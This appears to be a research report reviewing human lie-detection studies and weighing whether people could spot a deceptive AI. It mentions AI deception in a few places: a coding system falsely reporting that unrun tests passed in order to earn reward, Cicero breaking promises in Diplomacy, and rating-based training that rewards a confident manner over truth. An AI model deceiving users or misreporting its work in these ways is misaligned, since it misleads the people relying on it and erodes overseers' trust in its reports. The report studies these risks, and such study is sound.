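# Near-chance human lie detection and what it means for resisting deceptive AI

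## How lie detection is measured, and the 54 percent result

Since the early 1940s, psychologists have run experiments to measure how well people can tell whether someone is lying. When people judge strangers from words and behaviour alone, they sort lies from truths correctly about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some people conclude that humans would be helpless against an artificial intelligence that deceives them. Others answer that people outside the laboratory catch lies with records, witnesses and known motives, none of which are available in the experiments. Both sides accept the 54 percent figure but disagree about what it measures, so it matters how the experiments produce it.

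A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to be believed. A false statement made in good faith is an error. Since people disagree about whether machines have beliefs, this report defines a deceptive AI as a system that causes false beliefs in people because doing so serves a goal it was given or acquired, whether or not the system is conscious. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle because its training data had the wrong date makes an error. A coding system that reports passing tests it never ran, because such reports earn it a reward, is deceptive. A user may not be able to tell the two apart.

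### The standard experiment

A typical experiment needs senders and judges, as Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022) explain in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*. Senders make statements, some true and some deliberately false. Judges watch, hear or read the statements and say whether each one is a lie. The researchers know which statements are lies (the ground truth), established independently of the senders and judges, but the judges do not. A judge's accuracy is the share of statements he or she classifies correctly.

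In lie detection studies, half of the statements are usually lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the source of the 54 percent figure, pooled 384 groups of judges, 343 of which judged equal numbers of lies and truths. An even split makes scoring simple, because a judge who guesses or always answers "truth" will average 50 percent. It also sets the base rate of lies, their share of the statements, at 50 percent, which may be far from the rate in ordinary life.

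In a typical data set, reused by Levine and colleagues, fifty participants each answered eight short questions about things such as a favourite holiday destination, a least favourite class or their parents' occupation. They lied on four of the questions, chosen at random. Everyone then judged everyone else's answers without knowing that half were lies. The researchers excluded judgments by friends who already knew the truth, which left 19,348 judgments, of which 55 percent were correct.

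*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* reduced the encounter further, to a single written statement. Each of its 2,040 judges, recruited online, read one statement, knew that half of the statements in the pool were lies, and earned a £0.50 bonus for a correct answer. Only about 12 percent of the groups in Bond and DePaulo had any special incentive to get the answer right. In the typical study there, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, each 52 seconds long and from a different sender.

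So the judge has less than a minute of a stranger's behaviour to work with. The only useful information in it is behavioural cues, which are features of the speaker's face, voice or wording that might show whether the statement is a lie.

### What Bond and DePaulo found

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo searched for every English-language report on lie detection available to them before September 2005. They found 206 documents, 73 of them unpublished, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 senders. The 292 groups that gave lie-or-truth verdicts averaged 53.98 percent correct. Weighting the groups by the precision of their results gave an average of 53.46 percent.

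Judges correctly classified 61 percent of the truthful statements but only 47.55 percent of the deceptive ones (the abstract gives 47). On lies alone, they did slightly worse than a coin flip would.

The medium made some difference to accuracy. In the fifty studies that deliberately varied it, judges who saw silent video did worse than judges who had video with sound, sound alone or only a written transcript. Accuracy did not differ significantly among those last three groups. Across all the studies, accuracy was also lowest for video alone, at 50.5 percent, compared with 53.0 percent for audio alone and 54.0 percent for the two together. Judges who saw only the sender's face, or only the body, did no better than chance. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people expect liars to look fidgety and tormented, and that judges watching silent video have only this stereotype to go on.

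*I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) also found no significant effect of format, although the researchers had predicted that judges with both picture and sound would do worse than judges with audio or a transcript. Since chatbots mostly communicate in text, the transcript result is the most relevant to them. People reading text seem to detect lies about as well as people who can watch the speaker.

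Critics have long complained that the senders in these studies have little reason to lie well. More than 40 percent of the groups judged senders who did have some special motivation to succeed, so Bond and DePaulo could check. The answer depends on which comparison one trusts:

- Twenty studies manipulated motivation directly. In these, the lies of motivated senders were somewhat easier to tell from truths, by 0.17 on a scale where the whole human ability measures about 0.40.
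- Across all the studies, accuracy was 53.4 percent for unmotivated senders and 53.9 percent for motivated ones, which is no real difference.

The first comparison has better controls, and the second has far more data. Detection was far from reliable in both. Motivation did make people look less honest. In silent video, judges called 47 percent of motivated senders truthful, compared with 54 percent of unmotivated ones. The reviewers think people who are afraid of being disbelieved come to resemble the stereotype of a liar, even when they are telling the truth.

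Other conditions also changed accuracy only slightly. Unprepared lies were a little easier to catch than planned ones. Judges with some earlier exposure to a sender were 55.9 percent accurate, compared with 52.3 percent for judges without it. People talking directly with the sender believed the sender more often than onlookers did, but controlled experiments found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. Professional experience in fields such as policing did not clearly improve accuracy either.

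### Truth bias and discrimination

A judge who catches 47 percent of lies might be unable to tell lies from truths, or might see some difference but be reluctant to call people liars. The percentage correct does not distinguish between these two explanations, but signal detection theory does. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that the theory may apply wherever people must discriminate between two types of stimuli.

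In this model, every statement gives the judge some impression of dishonesty. Lies give a slightly stronger impression than truths on average, but the impressions overlap, like two bell curves of equal width with their centres a little apart. The judge says "lie" whenever the impression exceeds a chosen threshold. Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of a curve's width). Truth bias is the tendency to judge most statements truthful, whether or not they are, and corresponds to a threshold that is too high.

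Here are the rounded results for 100 lies and 100 truths:

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 47 | 53 |
| 100 truths | 39 | 61 |

Judges correctly classify 47 lies and 61 truths, or 108 of the 200 statements (54 percent). They show a truth bias, answering "truth" 114 times (57 percent) although only half of the statements are true.

For discrimination, let H be the share of lies that judges call lies (0.47) and F the share of truths that they call lies (0.39). A handout on signal detection from the University of Birmingham gives the formula as d' = z(H) − z(F). The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, and proportions below one half give negative numbers. So

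d' = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.075 − (−0.279) ≈ 0.20.

The centres of the two curves are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and the curves share about 92 percent of their area.

To convert d' back to a percentage, suppose the judge has no bias and puts the threshold halfway between the centres. Each centre is then d'/2 from the threshold, and the share of statements on the correct side is Φ(d'/2), where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve into a proportion. Φ(0.10) is 0.54, so accuracy is again 54 percent. An unbiased judge who was right 70 percent of the time would need a d' of about 1.05, and one who was right 90 percent of the time would need about 2.56.

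The same two numbers give the size of the bias. The standard formula, listed on the laboratory wiki OpenWetWare, is c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2, which here is about 0.18. Zero would mean no bias. If the judges dropped their truth bias altogether but gained no new ability, they would catch 54 lies in 100 instead of 47, and they would accuse 46 honest speakers in 100 instead of 39. With an even split of lies and truths, accuracy would stay at 54 percent, because judges who became more suspicious would wrongly accuse about one more honest speaker for each additional liar they caught.

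Real studies show the same trade-off. In Bond and DePaulo's review, groups that did better on lies tended to do worse on truths (a correlation of −0.53), and the reviewers attributed most of the differences between studies in these scores to where judges set the threshold. They also computed d' separately for 207 groups, and the average was 0.24. This is slightly above the 0.20 in the worked example because the example uses rounded figures and because they averaged group by group. A d' of 0.24 allows at most 54.8 percent accuracy.

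The review also reports a d of about 0.40, which measures something different from d', though people sometimes read the two as rival estimates. To get d, Bond and DePaulo took the percentage of truths that judges call truths, subtracted the percentage of lies they call truths, and divided the result by a standard deviation that mostly reflects how much judges differ from one another. In the example, the gap is 61 − 53 = 8 points. If each judge sees eight lies and eight truths, chance alone spreads the judges' scores by about 17 points, so d is a bit under 0.5. If each judge sees 32 lies and 32 truths, the spread halves and d doubles to about 0.9, but d' stays at 0.20 because the judges are no better at spotting lies.

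The authors can therefore call the ability "nontrivial" and still compare it to a coin flip. A d of 0.39 ranks above the 60th percentile of 474 effects studied in social psychology, so the ability is real and experiments detect it reliably. Levine and colleagues rightly object to rounding 54 percent down to chance. But d' is the relevant measure of whether a person can tell if one particular statement is a lie, and it is very small.

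### How stable the figure is

Accuracy in individual studies ranges from 31 to 73 percent, but most of the extreme results come from small studies. When Bond and DePaulo plotted accuracy against the number of judgments in each study, the points formed a funnel, widely scattered where there were few judgments and close to the average where there were many. The largest study in the review, with 10,304 judgments, found 54.3 percent. Half of all the groups fell between 50 and 58 percent, and fewer than one in seven exceeded 60 percent. After the reviewers removed the variation due to which judges happened to take part, the standard deviation between studies was 4.5 percentage points.

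Studies occasionally report accuracy of 70 percent. Bond and DePaulo criticize researchers who blame low accuracy on a flaw in earlier methods, correct it, and announce that their new result is the valid one. They say the rate never reaches a level of much practical use, and they think the occasional high score is most likely due to chance.

Levine and colleagues add a reason why small studies mislead. Judges are much alike, but senders vary, since some look honest when they lie and others look shifty when they tell the truth. A study that shows many judges the same one or two senders may therefore measure those senders' demeanour (how honest they seem, whether or not they are lying) more than the judges' skill at detection. Levine and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments by drawing from their 19,348 judgments. With 500 judgments per experiment, results varied about twice as much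 when 500 judges assessed one sender as when one judge assessed 500 senders. They advise against trusting a result outside 45 to 65 percent if it rests on fewer than 500 judgments or on just a few senders.

Earlier reviewers had put human ability somewhat higher. Robert Kraut averaged ten experiments in 1980 and got 57 percent, and Aldert Vrij's 2000 summary of 39 later studies got 56.6 percent. Pamela Kalbfleisch pooled the research for her doctoral dissertation and also judged humans to be poor lie detectors, finding that conditions changed the result only slightly. Reviews of studies with rating scales, where judges grade honesty by degrees, produced much higher estimates, with d values between 0.86 and 1.14. Bond and DePaulo found 107 groups of judges who had used such scales, many more than any of those reviews had, and the average d for these groups was 0.35.

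Recent experiments have found similar accuracy. *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* (2026) collected one judgment from each of 394 people, about half of them autistic, and 52.3 percent were correct. With so few judgments, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the result is consistent with 54 percent. Participants answered "truth" 67 percent of the time, a much stronger truth bias than in the older studies, and caught only 36 percent of the lies. In *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026), 330 younger and older adults watched videos of a person describing a picture, truthfully or not. Both age groups performed at around chance and thought they had done better.

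### What the experiments leave out

Bond and DePaulo wanted to know how well people detect lies unaided, so they excluded judges who had received training or instructions on detecting deception, or whom the researchers had told what to attend to. They also excluded judges with technical or systematic help, such as polygraph records, formal methods for scoring a statement's content, or behaviour coded from repeated viewings of a tape. They left out all studies in which the senders and judges already knew each other. Their other exclusions matter less to the argument and include participants under 17, senders who played an imaginary character, and studies with only lies or only truths.

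The reviewers chose to exclude aided judges and acquaintances, but the experiments also had limits of their own, which Bond and DePaulo name as their reservations about the field. Judges must decide on the spot and cannot investigate. They do not know what the sender stands to gain. The researchers make every sender lie, including people who hardly ever do, so judges can learn nothing from a sender's character or reputation. These limits remove outside evidence, which is information about whether a statement is true that does not come from how it was made, such as records, witnesses, objects and known motives.

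The reviewers conclude that many lies are undetectable for people who must judge "in real time with no special aids". Levine and colleagues put more weight on the conditions under which people judge. They regard the 54 percent result as one of the more reproducible findings in their field, but they think it shows that people do poorly under the usual experimental conditions, not that people are poor lie detectors.

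## The case that people cannot spot a deceptive AI

The pessimistic view begins with the 54 percent result and ends with a prediction about machines. As a list of premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. People cannot tell lies from truths by how a speaker looks, sounds or writes.
2. An AI gives off fewer behavioural cues than a person does.
3. People have no other defence that works in time.
4. Therefore people will usually believe a deceptive AI.

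This section reconstructs the argument, because writers who warn about deceptive AI mostly argue from examples. *AI deception*, a 2024 survey by Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues, collects cases of AI systems misleading people. One is Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, and which made promises to human players and then broke them. The survey's warnings about fraud, election tampering and loss of human control are based on what such systems have already done. The research on human lie detection comes from psychologists, many of whom had police officers and courts in mind, so anyone arguing that people cannot spot a deceptive AI has to combine their findings with the AI examples.

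A judge who cannot tell lies from truths does not have to believe the lies, since he could distrust everyone and be no less accurate. To conclude that people will usually believe a deceptive AI, the argument also needs truth bias. That bias was modest in Bond and DePaulo's data, where judges believed about 53 of every 100 lies, barely enough to count as "usually". If people are going to believe a deceptive AI much more often than that, the reason has to lie in the AI, most likely in its manner.

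### Why there is so little to read

In 2003, Bella DePaulo, one of the two reviewers behind the 54 percent figure, and her colleagues pooled 120 studies of 158 possible cues to lying, from blinking to the logical structure of a story. Nearly 75 percent of the cues had no relation to lying, according to *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), and most of the others had a weak one. Liars do not avoid eye contact more than honest people do, and they do not reliably fidget, blush or stumble over their words.

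Liars did differ from truth-tellers in a few ways. Their pupils were more dilated and their voices higher, perhaps because they were working harder to control themselves. They spoke more briefly and gave fewer details, and their stories were somewhat less plausible and less logically ordered.

These differences are real but small. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a median effect of a tenth of a standard deviation for 88 of the cues. With an effect that size, the scores of liars and truth tellers overlap by 96 percent. A judge who used only one such cue, and used it perfectly, would be right about 52 percent of the time.

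### Wrong cues or weak cues

Psychologists have two explanations for the poor results. People may look for the wrong cues, such as shifty eyes, or lies may produce few cues to find. The case that people cannot spot a deceptive AI depends on the second explanation, because if people merely used the wrong cues, a short course might teach them the right ones.

*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested the two explanations with the "lens model" of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who described perception as guesswork from uncertain signs. A judge cannot see a lie directly and infers it from the sender's behaviour, as a doctor infers a hidden tumour from symptoms. In the model, these behavioural cues lie between sender and judge like a lens. Each cue has two correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. A cue's validity is its correlation with actual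 lying, and its utilisation is its correlation with the sender being judged a liar.

These are some of the values that Hartwig and Bond collected. A minus sign means that more of the cue goes with less lying or fewer accusations of lying.

| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Statement is plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
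| Speaker has a pleasant face | −0.44 | −0.05 |
| Speaker seems cooperative | −0.41 | −0.32 |
| Statement is detailed | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Speaker averts gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Some of the samples are small. The figure for competence and actual lying, for example, comes from three studies with 90 senders between them.

People are bad at describing how they judge whether someone is lying. In a survey of 58 countries, averted gaze was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51. Yet gaze had a weaker relation to people's verdicts than 30 of the 66 cues that Hartwig and Bond examined, and eye contact had an even weaker one. The cues people respond to are more accurate than the ones they say they respond to. Across 57 cues, the correlation between a cue's utilisation (how strongly it relates to people's verdicts) and its validity (how strongly it relates to actual lying) was 0.59. In 25 samples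 where researchers had measured both on the same senders, it was 0.72.

The average cue had a correlation of 0.09 with lying and 0.25 with being judged a liar, so judges treat cues as nearly three times as informative as they are. When Hartwig and Bond scaled the judges' reactions down by that factor, the two correlations still differed significantly for only one cue, arm movements. Judges seem to use roughly the right cues but overestimate how informative they are.

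The lens model also breaks accuracy into parts. With accuracy measured as the correlation between verdicts and actual lying, the formula is

accuracy = R(lying) × R(verdict) × G.

R(lying) is how well a statistical combination of cues predicts whether the sender is lying. R(verdict) is how well a combination of the same cues predicts what the judge will say, and it falls when judges apply their own standards inconsistently. G is the correlation between the two predictions, so it is high when judges weight the cues as they should. Hartwig and Bond took the first two values and the overall accuracy from pooled studies and solved for G:

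0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

Ideal weighting of the cues (G = 1) would alone raise accuracy from 0.21 to 0.23, and perfectly consistent judges would alone raise it to 0.33. If behaviour revealed lying completely, accuracy would reach 0.59 even with no improvement in the judges. (The 0.21 is on a different scale from the 54 percent, and the two do not convert neatly.) In 249 lens-model studies of many other kinds of judgment, cues predicted the truth with a correlation of 0.80, and judges' accuracy averaged 0.56.

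Hartwig and Bond's value of 0.93 for G assumes that whatever the cues fail to predict about lying is unrelated to whatever they fail to predict about the verdict. If the two are slightly related, as they are in other fields, G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Poor use of cues would then explain more of people's errors, but the matching would still be about as good as in other kinds of judgment, and the shortage of good cues would remain the largest problem.

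Hartwig and Bond's later review, *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), pooled 144 samples with 26,866 messages and found that statistical combinations of cues could separate lies from truths with nearly 70 percent accuracy. Behaviour evidently carries more information than people extract from it. But a formula has advantages over people, because researchers measure the cues for it and set its weights using statements they already know to be true or false. Even so, it errs on about three statements in ten.

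In the same review, Hartwig and Bond addressed the objection that senders in experiments have too little at stake. They found that lies were about equally detectable across settings, including those where the liar was highly motivated or felt strong emotion. This counts against the view, held by some psychologists and interrogation trainers, that serious lies show in the face and voice.

### Experts, wizards and training

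People seem to differ little in their ability to detect lies, so the average of 54 percent probably doesn't hide a minority of excellent judges who could check AI systems for everyone else. In a second review, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo examined 247 samples of judges and found that the standard deviation in ability was less than one percentage point after they removed the variation due to chance. People differed more in how trusting they were than in how accurate they were.

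Experience does not help much. In 2006, Aamodt and Custer pooled 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists averaged 55.5 percent accuracy, compared with 54.2 percent for students and other lay people. Confidence, age, education and gender had no significant relation to accuracy.

In 2004 Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported that they had tested thousands of people and found 29 "wizards" of lie detection, who scored very highly on more than one test. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the result. Suppose that 10,000 people, each with a 54 percent chance of judging any statement correctly, take a test with ten statements. About 200 of them will get nine or ten right. If those 200 take a second such test, about 18 will get at least eight right. Those 18 will have two outstanding scores,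 even though they are no better at detecting lies than the other people tested.

O'Sullivan rejected this, and she and three colleagues later called the near-chance finding a "mistaken conclusion", arguing that the lies in most experiments matter too little to the liar. Bond and Uysal did not claim that wizards are impossible. Researchers could settle the question by giving the supposed wizards many new statements from many new senders and seeing whether they stay above 80 percent. Until the supposed wizards pass such a test, nobody can rely on them as a safeguard.

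*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained with untrained judges. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, with a gain of 0.42 on lies but only 0.06 on truths. If each judge assesses 16 statements, chance gives the judges' scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so the overall gain is roughly four points, which would take a group from 54 to about 58 percent.

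The pattern of the gains from training is more encouraging than their size. Trained people caught more liars without doing noticeably worse on truths. This suggests that they learned something, because if they had only become more suspicious, they would also have accused more honest speakers. Hauch and colleagues found larger gains when the training concerned what people say than when it concerned how they look or sound.

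Training in facial cues has done worse. Some instructors teach people to spot micro-expressions, very brief facial movements that supposedly reveal a hidden emotion. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to this training, a bogus course or no training. The trained group did no better than the others. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States trained airport security staff to look for 92 cues, in a programme that cost about $900 million. Verschuere and colleagues include it among the programmes that teach many cues and have had limited success.

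### Judging by detail alone

Verschuere and colleagues think such programmes fail because they overload people with dozens of conflicting cues, nearly all of them weak. They propose using only the best cue. If this works, the claim that people cannot read lies from behaviour is too strong.

They chose detail as the cue. In their first three studies, judges read students' accounts of their past 15 minutes on campus. Half of the students described an ordinary visit. The others had just carried out a mock theft of an exam and invented an innocent story. Some judges rated how truthful each account was, using any cue they liked. Others rated only how detailed or how verifiable it was, and nobody told them that lying was involved.

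The judges who rated truthfulness gave lies and truths almost identical ratings. Those who rated detail gave truths clearly higher scores, and a fourth study found the same with German interview transcripts. To classify statements as truths or lies, the researchers averaged several judges' ratings of each statement, chose the best cutoff in one study, and applied it to the data from another. This method classified 65 to 67 percent of statements correctly using ratings of detail, 69 to 70 percent using ratings of verifiability, and 50 to 52 percent using ratings of truthfulness.

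These percentages pool the judgments of several people, which raises accuracy. Individual judges in the last two studies were right 59 and 66 percent of the time when they used detail alone, and 54 and 59 percent when they also had to consider three other cues. An unbiased judge who is right 66 percent of the time has a d' of about 0.8, four times the figure for unaided judges.

The most striking result came from live interviews in which four interviewers questioned 44 people, scored their answers for detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored six or more. They judged 79 percent of the people correctly, and 67 percent of the liars. But Levine and colleagues ask for 500 judgments before trusting a figure so high, and this study had only 44. Its margin of error is about 12 points either way.

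*A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated the last two studies with 549 people. Judges who used detail with an explicit rule for reaching a verdict were right 67 percent of the time, about as often as in the original studies. Those who used detail without the rule were right 62.4 percent of the time. Judges with four cues were right 64.2 percent of the time, much more often than in the original studies.

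The advantage of one cue over four shrank, and it disappeared without the explicit rule. This undermines the theory that people do badly because they have too many cues to handle. It weakens the practical claim less, because detail was among the four cues and all three groups scored above 54 percent. The replication had no group of unguided judges, so it could not show how much guidance of any kind improves accuracy.

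Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, did include unguided judges, in three studies with 109, 88 and 144 participants. The detail rule beat unguided judgment each time, including when people watched videos. In two of the studies the speakers behaved against the stereotype, with honest ones looking away and liars holding the viewer's gaze. The rule still helped, but the misleading gaze had some influence on people who were supposed to be ignoring it. (Verschuere is also an author of this paper, so the replication by Zickfeld and Elbæk is the more independent test.)

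Few people would think of the rule on their own. Bogaard and colleagues asked 246 people whether liars give more or less detail than truth tellers. About 35 percent correctly said less, and 37 percent said more. Better knowledge of verbal cues correlated weakly with rating true statements as credible and did not correlate with doubting false ones. Knowing a fact about liars apparently helps little unless someone also supplies a procedure for applying it.

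The reply therefore refutes the premise as stated, because people can do clearly better than 54 percent from wording alone if they know what to look for. Whether that helps against an AI depends on why detail helps people tell honest accounts from lies. Lob and colleagues give two reasons. An honest person describes a memory, which comes with sights, places and times, while a liar has to make them up. Inventing details is also risky, because someone could check them, so many liars stay vague.

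Neither reason carries over to a language model. It can write a paragraph full of names, times and street corners as easily as a vague one, and it has no memory of an afternoon on campus in either case. A user who believes any statement scoring six or more for detail would believe nearly everything a fluent system writes. Verschuere and colleagues raise a version of this problem for human liars, who might add details once the stakes are high enough. They also limit their claim to accounts of past events by people who are able and willing to be specific. Much of what people ask an AI doesn't concern past events, such as whether a contract is safe to sign or a program works.

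### A manner chosen to be believed

The claim that an AI gives off fewer cues than a person has less direct evidence than the claim about human judges, because the research on cues was done on people. The case for extending that research to AI is that the known cues have human causes. Dilated pupils and a raised voice come from a body under strain, which a system that communicates in text does not have. Liars tell thin stories because inventing details takes effort and is risky, but a language model can invent them with almost no effort or risk.

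This could be wrong if a deceptive AI has cues of its own, which psychologists have not catalogued because human liars don't show them. For instance, it may contradict itself when a user asks the same question in ten different ways, and it will keep answering. Its internal activity might also differ when it deceives, though only a machine could read that. A person who reads a single answer once can't use either cue.

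People's reliance on demeanour is a stronger reason for pessimism than the absence of cues to lying. In experiments published in 2011, Timothy Levine and colleagues first identified speakers who looked honest or dishonest whether or not they were lying. In one test, the honest-looking people told the truth and the dishonest-looking people lied. In the other, they swapped the roles. Judges did very well on the first test and worse than chance on the second. The choice of speakers explained as much as 98 percent of the variation in accuracy. Judges responded consistently to the speakers' manner, which did not depend on whether the speakers were lying.

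In Hartwig and Bond's analysis, seeming competent correlates more strongly with being believed than any other feature of manner does, but it has almost no correlation with being honest. A pleasant face and a pleasant voice also correlate with being believed but hardly at all with honesty. Sounding uncertain has a correlation of 0.43 with being doubted but only 0.14 with lying.

The people who run an AI system can choose its face, voice and manner, while a human con artist is largely limited to his own. They can also test a hundred versions of a message and keep the one that readers trust. This kind of selection can also happen unintentionally. Developers commonly adjust chatbots according to people's ratings of their answers, and if people rate confident, competent-sounding answers more highly, the training favours that manner, whether or not the answers are true.

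Signal detection theory shows how much this could matter. Suppose a speaker's manner makes everything they say seem less dishonest by one standard deviation, and the judges from the earlier worked example, with their d' of 0.20, keep the same threshold. They would now believe about 86 percent of the lies, up from 53 percent, and 90 percent of the truths. Their d' would still be 0.20. Their accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths, which is what the experiment usually measures, would fall only from 54 to 52 percent, even though the speaker would get away with far more lies.

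The argument could get from "people cannot tell" to "people will usually believe" in this way. The one standard deviation is an illustration, not a measurement of any AI system. The judges' threshold might also change. People who know that an AI wrote a message may start out more suspicious and doubt true and false statements alike. Only experiments with AI deceivers can show whether they do.

### No other defence in time

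Even if people cannot tell from an AI's behaviour that it is deceiving them, and its manner inclines them to trust it, they could still find out in some other way. The pessimist therefore has to argue that no other way works soon enough. People often consult an AI because they do not know the answer and have no quick way to find it, and checking everything it says would remove most of the benefit of asking. Some decisions also leave no time to check, as when a caller with a familiar voice wants a bank transfer within ten minutes.

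How quickly people need to detect an AI's lie depends on the harm it could do. A customer misled by a chatbot about a shop's opening hours loses half an hour, but someone misled about a drug's safety may discover the lie too late for the discovery to help. The claim that "people will usually believe a deceptive AI" covers both cases, though an argument that fits the second does not necessarily fit the first. The claim could also be true of most single statements without establishing how long people would go on believing them.

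The lie detection experiments cannot support this part of the argument, because they left out outside evidence and so did not test how well it works. Results from Verschuere's verifiability rule suggest that it may work rather well. Judges using the rule looked for activities that a camera had recorded, a card payment had documented or a named witness had seen, and they found fewer in the lies than in the true accounts. The simplest explanation is that liars avoid such claims because they expect somebody to check.

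## The case that lies are caught by evidence and context

People who hold this view accept the 54 percent figure but deny that it describes how people deal with liars in daily life. Somebody who hears a doubtful story can wait, ask a friend, look for a receipt or remember that the speaker owes money. The standard experiment tests people without any of these aids. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Timothy Levine sums up more than thirty years of research by saying that most lies outside the laboratory are discovered afterwards, through a confession or evidence that the statement was false, and that very few are discovered because someone watched the liar closely at the time.

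The pessimist's premise that behavioural cues are weak fits this view equally well. If liars give away as little as Hartwig and Bond found, people who do catch them must be using something else. Levine (2014) accordingly gives more weight to what a speaker says, understood in its context, than to nonverbal behaviour. *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, his paper, argues that people believe what they hear until something makes them suspicious.

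### How people say they found out

In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Levine and three colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie they had uncovered and describe how they found out and how long it took. The students mostly named other people's information, confessions and physical evidence. Outside evidence was credited by 62 percent, while 2.4 percent said that the liar's words or manner alone had revealed the lie. That figure rises to 11.3 percent if it includes cases in which behaviour worked together with something else. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and the students had typically learned the truth hours, weeks or months later. Levine regards the study as a turning point in the understanding of lie detection, according to Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015).

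*How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) lists four replications by other researchers, including one with customs officers. In another of the four, 75 American students each described a lie they had discovered. Physical evidence had exposed 37 percent of the lies, other people 36 percent, confessions 15 percent, and a conflict with what the student already knew 7 percent. Behaviour alone had exposed one of the 75. When Masip and Sánchez pooled the four studies available to them in 2019, 82 percent of the signs people mentioned were outside evidence and 17 percent were behavioural.

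Police officers give similar answers. For *Police Detection of Deception* (2015), the Spanish psychologists Jaume Masip and Carmen Herrero asked local officers and members of the public how lies can be detected, and then how they had detected a particular lie. Both groups said that lies can be detected mainly from behaviour, but they had uncovered the particular lies mainly through evidence and information from other people. The officers described one lie from work and one from their private lives, and their answers were much the same for both. Years of dealing with liars had apparently not changed their belief in behavioural cues.

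One replication, by Sánchez and Masip (2020), had a different result. *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* put the same two questions to seventy students, most of them in criminology. The 26 who described one specific lie mentioned an average of 3.1 behavioural cues and 1.8 pieces of outside evidence. Their general beliefs had leaned much further towards behaviour (4.8 against 0.3), so the shift was in the expected direction, but they still mentioned behaviour more than evidence. The researchers think these students listed everything that had made them suspicious as well as what had convinced them they had been lied to. One student, for instance, described a friend who gave vague answers about a visit to the doctor and kept changing the subject. The student then asked the friend's sister, who revealed that the doctors suspected cancer.

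Sánchez and Masip also cite research showing that people's answers depend on how the question is worded. In one experiment, some students explained how they had discovered a lie and others how they had come to suspect one. Behaviour alone accounted for 1 percent of the discoveries and 43 percent of the suspicions. People may notice that a friend is evasive, ask around, and later report only that the friend's sister told them the truth. If this is common, Park and colleagues recorded only the last step, and behaviour matters more than their percentages suggest. But the students described only cases in which they believed somebody had lied. The experiment didn't count the times someone seemed evasive and a search turned up nothing, so the suspicions may have been no more accurate than verdicts in the laboratory.

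### Lies found and lies missed

In recall studies, people describe how they discovered particular lies, so the results can show how those lies came out but not how many never did. Suppose a group of people hear 1,000 lies and discover 50 of them, 41 through outside evidence. A researcher who asked about the discovered lies would find that 82 percent came out through outside evidence. The figure could also be 82 percent if the group had discovered 900 of the lies.

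The diary study by Sánchez and colleagues comes closer to counting how often people discover lies. For ten weeks, 25 students filled in an online survey every time they thought they had discovered a lie. They reported 67 lies. Four more students signed up but reported nothing, and when asked, said they had discovered none. Across all 29 students, that is about one discovered lie per person every four weeks.

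Research on lying suggests that people tell one or two lies a day on average, so they should hear at least that many. If each student heard just one a day, each heard about 70 in ten weeks and caught two or three, or roughly 3 percent. This estimate is crude, because a few people tell most of the lies and the students may have ignored trivial ones. But it would have to be off by a factor of about fifteen for the students to have caught half the lies they heard. The researchers also conclude that many lies go undetected when nothing prompts a doubt.

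In 61 percent of the cases in the diaries where a lie came out, the student had suspected nothing. Of the 58 clues that exposed these unsuspected lies, 48 were outside evidence. Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a man whose girlfriend says that she has to study all weekend, and who later sees a photograph of her at a party. Students who did suspect a lie looked for outside evidence and also watched or tested the other person's behaviour, which accounted for about a third of the methods they used. When they named the most useful method, though, they chose one aimed at outside evidence 14 times out of 19 and a behavioural one four times.

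The students discovered lies faster than participants in the 2002 study did. They caught 43 percent of the lies within ten minutes and 36 percent on the next day or later. People asked to recall any lie from their past may tend to choose a dramatic one that took a long time to discover, while a diary also records small lies that are discovered at once.

These are still the students' own reports, and nobody verified them. The students rated their certainty at 4.5 out of 5 on average, but they could have been wrong. The researchers also asked only for lies told face to face, and about 80 percent came from people the students saw often. A listener usually knows such a person's habits and friends, but few people know anything comparable about a chatbot.

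### Experiments that put context back

Because experimenters know which statements are lies, they can measure how much outside evidence improves people's judgments. Masip and Herrero's *New Approaches in Deception Detection II. Active Interviewing Strategies and Contextual Information* summarises eight such experiments, published by Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw in 2010. Judges who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on were right 57 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for judges who also had information about the situation. The judges with that information did about equally well on truths (74 percent) and lies (75 percent). Discrimination between truths and lies (d') rose from about 0.4 to 1.3.

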